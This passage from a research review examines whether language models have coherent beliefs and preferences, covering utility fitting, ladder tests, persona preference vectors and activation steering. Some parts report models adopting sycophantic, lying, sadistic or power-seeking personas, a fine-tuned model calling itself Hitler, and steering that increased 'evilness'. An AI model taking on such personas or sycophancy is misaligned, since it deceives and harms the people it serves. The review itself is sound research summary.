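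The result wouldn't make sense even if the models had revised their estimates when they saw the price. A model that moves from 70% to 55% should still bet on the event, only less. Difficulty with betting doesn't explain the result for the stronger models either, since GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on a coin toss. Each model's bets also stayed fairly consistent when the researchers changed its goal from maximising expected money to maximising the expected logarithm of its wealth, so the bets weren't random. They may reflect a different estimate that the model forms when told to act as an expert trader, which would support the view that beliefs vary with the role. But a habit such as backing the less likely outcome would produce the same pattern.

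Researchers also tested whether models defend the answers they are most confident about when a user challenges them. A score of 1 means perfect consistency, and −1 means that a model gives way most often when it is most confident. GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.04 or 0.59, depending on how the researchers measured its confidence. On average, all the models stood by correct answers more often than wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, kept 61% of its correct answers and 27% of its wrong ones.

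Smolin and Wilder reach a more favourable conclusion, partly because their test is less demanding. Pal and colleagues treat one reply as the model's belief and compare the next reply with what an ideal agent would do. Smolin and Wilder infer the belief from many replies and allow for noise and different decision thresholds. In a stricter test, they fitted their method to some ways of posing a decision, such as stating the penalty for each mistake, and predicted answers to another, such as a bet. They also predicted decisions on a subject left out of the fitting. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate and explained about 60% to 80% of the variation in responses. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one didn't improve them. The predictions were considerably less accurate for weaker models.

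The two studies also measure different kinds of coherence. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that an agent can truthfully hold beliefs that break the rules of probability. Someone might put the chance of rain at 90% and of no rain at 60%, and reliably take an umbrella because of the first figure. Their beliefs would guide their action but still be incoherent. Smolin and Wilder's results show that one number per case accounts for much of how an agent acts, but not that the numbers for related cases are consistent with each other.

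Inconsistent probabilities can also come from noise on top of a coherent picture. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models break the rules of probability in some of the same ways as people. When a question was repeated, the answers varied most for events with middling probabilities and least for events near 0% or 100%. You would get the same pattern from someone who imagines a few possible outcomes and answers with the fraction that include the event. With n imagined outcomes and a true probability of p, the variance of the answer is p(1 − p)/n, which is largest when p is one half. Such a person would give incoherent answers even if the imagined outcomes all came from one coherent picture.

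### Scale, reasoning and later training

The most recent test looks only for glaring contradictions. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, wrote 175 short questions that were clear and mostly had high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, because models can also vary their answers when a question is ambiguous or the choice doesn't matter. They asked each model every question 20 times. Another model then sorted the 20 answers into positions that no one person could sincerely hold together. If a share pₖ of the answers take position k, the spread is

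H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

and e to the power H gives the effective number of positions. It is 2 if the answers split evenly between two positions, and 1.22 if 19 agree and one doesn't.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models averaged 1.06. All 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. Graham and colleagues don't claim that this proves the models are coherent. Some of the questions are about values or the model itself rather than facts about the world, and repeating one prompt can't show whether a model would give the same answer when it adopts a different persona.

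They also dispute Hägele and colleagues (2026), who divided models' errors into systematic and random ones and found that the random share grew as models became larger and reasoned for longer. Graham and colleagues report that most standard measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the same data. Both findings could be true. Suppose a small model makes 30 systematic errors and 10 random ones in 100 questions, and a large model makes 2 and 3. The random share rises from 25% to 60%, but the large model contradicts itself less often.

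Other evidence on scale is mixed. The larger Llama models handled negation better in tests by Bao and colleagues. But when Haller and colleagues altered the wording of statements, the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost the most accuracy on one kind of probe, and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model lost the least. When the researchers asked the models directly whether each statement was true, the larger Llama models were slightly more robust, so the loss of accuracy may come partly from the difficulty of fitting a probe to a larger network. In the diabetes test, the smallest model was the most consistent, which shows that general ability doesn't guarantee consistent updating.

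Reasoning helps in some ways. Pal and colleagues found that asking models to state their confidence made most of them more consistent about standing by confident answers more often than doubtful ones. But Smolin and Wilder found that two lines of reasoning about the same case can end in different probabilities, so reasoning can make each reply more orderly while increasing the differences between replies.

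Few studies compare base models with assistants directly. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) tested whether models accept what follows from their other answers, and found that base Mistral models did about as well as the instruction-tuned versions. Ying and colleagues tested probes trained on four types of truth on sycophantic answers. The probes scored 74% in two base Llama models, compared with 62% and 59% in the corresponding assistants. Post-training seems to have made the models' representation of truth less unified by separating sycophancy from other kinds of falsehood. Both results suggest that whatever consistency these models have comes largely from predictive training.

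Further training can also make a model less consistent. Graham and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4.1 that had been further trained on narrow material. When asked 20 times who it was, a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible descriptions of itself. It also lost 16 points on a test of school mathematics, so some of its contradictions may reflect general damage. A version trained on facts that match Hitler's biography often identified itself as Hitler, but it was just as likely to name Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" For two versions trained on politically slanted answers about economics, mixing ordinary material into the extra training restored the original model's level of consistency.

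## Whether models have one set of preferences or many

A model that answers every factual question consistently could still rank outcomes differently in each role it plays. If its values are as unified as its beliefs, its ranking should stay about the same when its role changes. Most experiments have tested only the default assistant role, so they can show whether the assistant has a stable ranking but not whether the model ranks outcomes differently in other roles.

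### Forced choices and fitted utilities

For *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and his colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option is counted as indifferent.

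They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the choices. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x with a probability of Φ(0.71), or 76%. The researchers searched for the means and variances that best fitted the observed choices, then checked how well these predicted other choices. The better the predictions, the more the model behaves like an agent with one ranking and some noise.

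As models got larger, the fit improved, their choices became more decisive, and their preferences formed fewer cycles. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. Choosing at random within each pair would give 25%, because two of the eight possible combinations of choices are cycles.

These results are evidence against a mixture in which three personas with the rankings in the earlier example take turns answering, because cycles would then be common. But the questions all had the same short wording, which probably brought out the same persona every time. A model whose default persona has a stable ranking would pass this test even if its other personas had quite different rankings. Andrews recommends testing coherence within one fixed role, and these results are best read as such a test of the default assistant.

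They are also compatible with the money pumps that Chadwick and colleagues built against real models. A trader needs only one cycle to run a money pump, and 500 outcomes give about 20.7 million different sets of three. If 0.5% of those sets formed cycles, there would be about 100,000 cycles.

A choice between outcomes also depends on beliefs. The prompt asks which "implied" state of the world the model would prefer, so the answer depends on what the model thinks each option implies. Someone who hears that AIs can now own property might infer a lot about what else has happened. Smolin and Wilder used a model's decisions and stated probabilities to infer its beliefs. The same approach could show whether a landlord persona and a tenant persona that choose different flats still agree about which ones will grow mould.

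### The ladder test

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that it is too easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. They wanted to know whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases. For example, someone who prefers a slow laptop to a new bicycle should also prefer a fast laptop to the bicycle.

The researchers took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each by varying a single property, producing seven-rung ladders. GPT-5.5 then checked whether the order of the rungs was clear, and 100 of the 146 ladders passed. They compared every rung with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, with half the trials in each presentation order.

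This gives 3,000 curves per model, which show how often each of a ladder's seven rungs beats one fixed statement. They call a curve strictly monotone if it never falls from one rung to the next better one. The table shows the percentage of curves that met this condition for the models they tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
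| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning greatly raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered GLM-4.5's. Scores didn't rise steadily with size. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and the small Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning mode, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that coherent values emerge with scale. However, developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, a process called distillation, so a small model's preferences may come from a larger model. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation may even make preferences more coherent.

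The measure is strict, because each curve has six steps and fails if it falls at any of them. If a model's curves had an independent 10% chance of falling at each step, only 53% would pass (0.9⁶). By the same calculation, GPT-5.4's scores correspond to a fall at about 14% of steps without reasoning and 9% with it, and Claude Opus 4.6's score with reasoning corresponds to a rate below 4%. The choices of all these models clearly depend on the rungs. Across the 16 configurations tested, 77% of the curves had a statistically significant trend.

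Ajayi and colleagues defend the strict measure by pointing out that the models agree with the order of the rungs. When asked to choose between two rungs of the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97% of the time on average. A fall can therefore conflict with the model's own ranking. If a model prefers the fifth rung to the fourth, the fourth to the bicycle, and the bicycle to the fifth, its preferences form a cycle like the tea drinker's.

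But many falls don't create a cycle. A curve fails if one rung beats the bicycle 90% of the time and the next beats it 70% of the time, even though the model usually prefers both to the bicycle. The statistical model in *Utility Engineering* can predict such a fall. Suppose the utilities of the bicycle and the fourth rung have means of 0 and 1, each with a variance of 1, and the fifth rung's utility has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 3. The fourth rung beats the bicycle 76% of the time, but the fifth beats it only 73% of the time because the fifth rung's utility varies more. The fifth still beats the fourth 54% of the time because its mean is higher.

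In another respect the measure is lenient, since a flat curve passes. If a model prefers the fixed statement to every rung, the curve stays at zero and can't fall. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score but the smallest share of curves with a significant trend, 58%, and its average win rate hardly changed from the bottom rung to the top. Some of its high score may come from fixed statements that it preferred to every rung or to none.

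Monotonicity was lowest for ladders about religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that on these topics models may be reproducing real disagreements in their training text. This would fit a conditional mixture, but only one of the 100 ladders is about religion and three are about personal freedom, so a few unusual examples could easily explain the low averages.

A perfect score would not show whether a model has one ranking or many, because nearly everyone would put the rungs in the same order. A landlord and a tenant both prefer a mild recession to a severe one, for example, so a model playing both roles could order the rungs correctly each time and still prefer a higher rent as the landlord and a lower one as the tenant.

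### Whether preferences work as incentives

People usually try harder when doing so can get them something they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same is true of seven assistants. They first made the models choose among policies and among ways of saving lives that differed in the nationality, religion or species of those saved. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, so each model's answers closely followed a ranking.

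They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt said a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won a competition. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the promised outcome.

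| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. The second shows that the models could write better when told to, and that the judges could detect the improvement. But the models didn't write better for an outcome they had ranked highly.

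We would expect this from an agent that cares only about giving certain answers to certain questions. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent forced choices shouldn't count as evidence that a preference motivates a model in other settings.

There are other explanations. In three of the four sets of outcomes, the low-ranked option still saved lives, and someone who would rather save one group than another might work just as hard to save either. The models may also not have believed in the sponsor. The harmful outcomes did affect quality, so consequences sometimes matter. But the researchers chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and this effect may come from a trained reluctance to help with anything harmful.

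### One preference vector for several personas

Forced choices alone can't show whether personas with different preferences rely on the same internal machinery. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of two models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. They had each model choose which of two tasks to carry out, drawing the pairs from a pool of 6,000 that included maths problems, stories and harmful requests. They fitted utilities to the choices by the same method as *Utility Engineering*, then trained a linear probe to predict each task's utility from the model's activations. They call the probe's learned direction a preference vector.

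On new tasks, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. It stayed above 0.8 on topics the probe hadn't seen in training. A probe trained on a separate network that only encodes text did worse, which suggests the vector captures more than the subject of the task.

The researchers then gave Gemma six other personas: a mathematician, a strategist who wants power, a contrarian, a slacker, a sadist (the "evil persona"), and Aura, an AI that believes it has an inner life. The rankings differed widely. The closest pair, the mathematician and the strategist, had a correlation of only 0.51, and the evil persona's ranking had a correlation of −0.15 with the default assistant's. This shows how far one network's rankings can diverge, but not how far they usually do, because the researchers chose personas with different tastes and told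 each one what to like.

The researchers applied the probe trained on the assistant to the activations of the six other personas. For all six, its scores predicted the persona's choices better than the assistant's own utilities did, which would not be expected if the vector recorded only what the assistant would like. For the evil persona, the correlation was 0.24 for the probe's scores and −0.15 for the assistant's utilities. They then trained a probe on each persona and applied it to the activations of every other persona, and all 42 combinations gave the same result.

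The overlap is far from complete, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. Probes also remained biased towards the persona they were trained on. When the researchers trained a probe on one of the six personas and applied it to another, its scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with the first persona's utilities and only 0.43 with the second's. A probe trained on the mathematician may partly detect that a task involves mathematics, which is true whichever persona the model adopts.

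#### Changing the persona's values

Gilg and colleagues also compared 500 harmful tasks with harmless tasks on the same subjects, each followed by an answer that fulfilled the request, written in as the model's reply. Gemma's preference vector scored the harmful tasks 4.52 points lower on average under the default assistant, but 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. The text-encoding network gave the harmful tasks lower scores in both cases, so the reversal probably reflects more than a change in the words of the prompt. However, it appeared only in Gemma and only after the answer. In Gemma at the end of the request, and in Qwen at both points, the gap shrank towards zero without reversing.

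A similar test used true and false statements that the models had classified correctly. Under the default assistant persona, Gemma's preference vector scored the true statements higher, by 1.9 standard deviations. When the prompt told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar, the false ones scored higher, by 1.84 standard deviations. Since the order reversed with the persona, the vector can't simply represent truth. But Gemma must still have been distinguishing true statements from false ones while it played the liar, or the two groups' scores couldn't have stayed so far apart. The liar seems to share the assistant's beliefs about which statements are true but to favour different ones. This is close to what we would expect if beliefs are unified and values are not, although the effect was smaller in Qwen.

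#### Steering the choices

To test whether the vector affects what Gemma does, the researchers added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Averaged over the six personas, this moved the probability of choosing the first task from about 5% at one extreme to about 95% at the other. For the assistant, the probability moved from 1% to 99%, and a random direction had no effect.

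Steering could also make the evil persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one, against that persona's instructions, so the vector doesn't just make the model follow its role more closely. The researchers don't rule out that steering works partly by making one task more prominent in the context.

In open-ended conversation, the same steering raised the evil persona's average evilness rating from 3.14 to 4.9. It left the assistant's rating at 1.02, the bottom of the scale, but changed the assistant's tone and how willing it was to help.

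When the researchers removed the vector from Gemma's activations, 98% to 99% of the model's choices stayed the same, so other directions must also carry enough information about its preferences to determine them. In Qwen, steering had almost no effect at any of the six layers they tried, although the probe predicted that model's choices well. The steering trial in Qwen used only ten pairs of tasks.

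### A shared code with different contents

These results fit the idea that personas share a code for value but differ in what they value. The code is a little like the word "mine", which a landlord and a tenant both use for different things. A network that learned one way to represent "what this speaker favours" could use it to predict both of them instead of learning a separate one for each, as we would expect from the compression argument.

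It would also explain why steering works on personas with opposed preferences. If the vector represents roughly "favoured by the current speaker", adding it to a harmless task makes that task attractive to the sadist persona. A vector for "harmless" should have made the task less attractive to that persona.

Some people suspect that a single agent with its own preferences underlies every persona. Gilg and colleagues looked for signs of this in the errors that probes made when applied to a new persona. If the assistant's preferences lay beneath every role, the errors should resemble the assistant's preferences more than any other persona's. After controlling for the preferences of the persona the probe was trained on and the persona it was applied to, the errors most resembled the mathematician's preferences. The assistant's came second, about level with Aura's and the strategist's. The researchers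 conclude that there is no clear set of persona-independent preferences.

The test could miss an underlying set of preferences that resembled none of the seven personas. The structure remaining in the errors also slightly resembled the preferences of every persona except the evil one, a sadist. This could happen if most personas follow a common scale that the sadist reverses. Such a scale would unify the personas less than a single underlying agent would, because the sadist would still choose by his own ranking.

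Whether the code is shared may also depend on the model. In small Llama models that other researchers had trained to have particular characters, with no persona prompt, the assistant's probe again predicted each character's preferences better than the assistant's utilities did. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, the assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the assistant's utilities. They suggest that smaller models may have to represent different preferences in a shared space, while larger ones have enough capacity to represent them separately. Another possible explanation is that this kind of training creates a new representation, whereas a prompt uses an existing one.

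### What base models show

Nearly all of these experiments used assistants, so post-training could have produced the stable ranking, the preference vector, or both. Prompting an assistant to play a sadist doesn't remove this training. Tests on base models would be better evidence, but a base model may not treat a forced choice as a question to answer.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and recorded the most probable option number. In every set of questions, each model picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time, so the researchers don't interpret these answers as values.

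A model that always picks the first option may still assign probabilities that depend on what the options are. Suppose it gives the first option a probability of 90% when that option is good health and 80% when it is illness. It picks the first option both times, but its probability for health is 90% in one order and 20% in the other, an average of 55%.

This may be why Ajayi and colleagues found more structure in the base version of GLM-4.5, which they scored by its probabilities. Only 10.1% of its curves never fell, the lowest share for any model, but 87.4% had a significant trend, more than for the assistant versions of GLM-4.5. The 10.1% figure may be partly an artefact of the scoring. The other models' win rates come from 20 trials, so points on a curve can easily tie, for example at 0% or 100%, and a tie doesn't count as a fall. If the researchers used the base model's probabilities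 directly, exact ties would be rare, and even a tiny dip would count as a fall.

GLM-4.5 probably had a graded sense of better and worse outcomes before post-training. But a model that only imitated people would show the same trend, since most people prefer the better outcomes.

The main experiment by Liu and colleagues is more informative about divided values because it controls the mixture of opinions. They took survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answered differently, and wrote 25 variants of each question they used for training. They gave some variants the Democratic answer and the rest the Republican answer, without identifying the speaker. They first trained the base models on these answers with ordinary fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the given answer just as predictive training does. Some models then also went through reinforcement learning or other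 training on preferences.

When the text was evenly balanced, the models mostly ended up nearly balanced too. With other mixtures, versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had only the fine-tuning ranged from 0% to 99% agreement with the Democratic side. If predictive training had given this model firm political values, a couple of thousand short examples should not have moved it so easily in both directions. But the examples might have overwritten weaker values, as in the experiment on model specifications.

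An ideal predictor would reproduce the proportions in the text, but these models exaggerated them. On questions about party politics, the more common side's share of the answers was on average about 12 percentage points higher than its share of the text, across all the training methods. Choosing the most probable answer produces some exaggeration, because a model that gives one side 70% will choose it every time. But Liu and colleagues report that the exaggeration remained when they used the full probabilities. Post-training on a mixture of opinions can therefore make a model's opinions look more uniform than those of the people it learned from. Asking the models to reason before answering mostly removed the exaggeration.

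Models that had learned mostly Democratic answers to one set of questions also gave more Democratic answers to a second set that the training didn't cover, and likewise for Republican answers. The base models had probably already learned which opinions tend to go together, much as the small networks of Joshi and colleagues inferred an author's fourth operator from the other three. Some of the effect could come from similar questions appearing in both sets. When the two groups were instead graduates and people with a high-school education or less, the models' answers to the new questions moved only about half as far from an even balance. Supporters of a political party may be a more recognisable type of speaker than people with a particular level of education.
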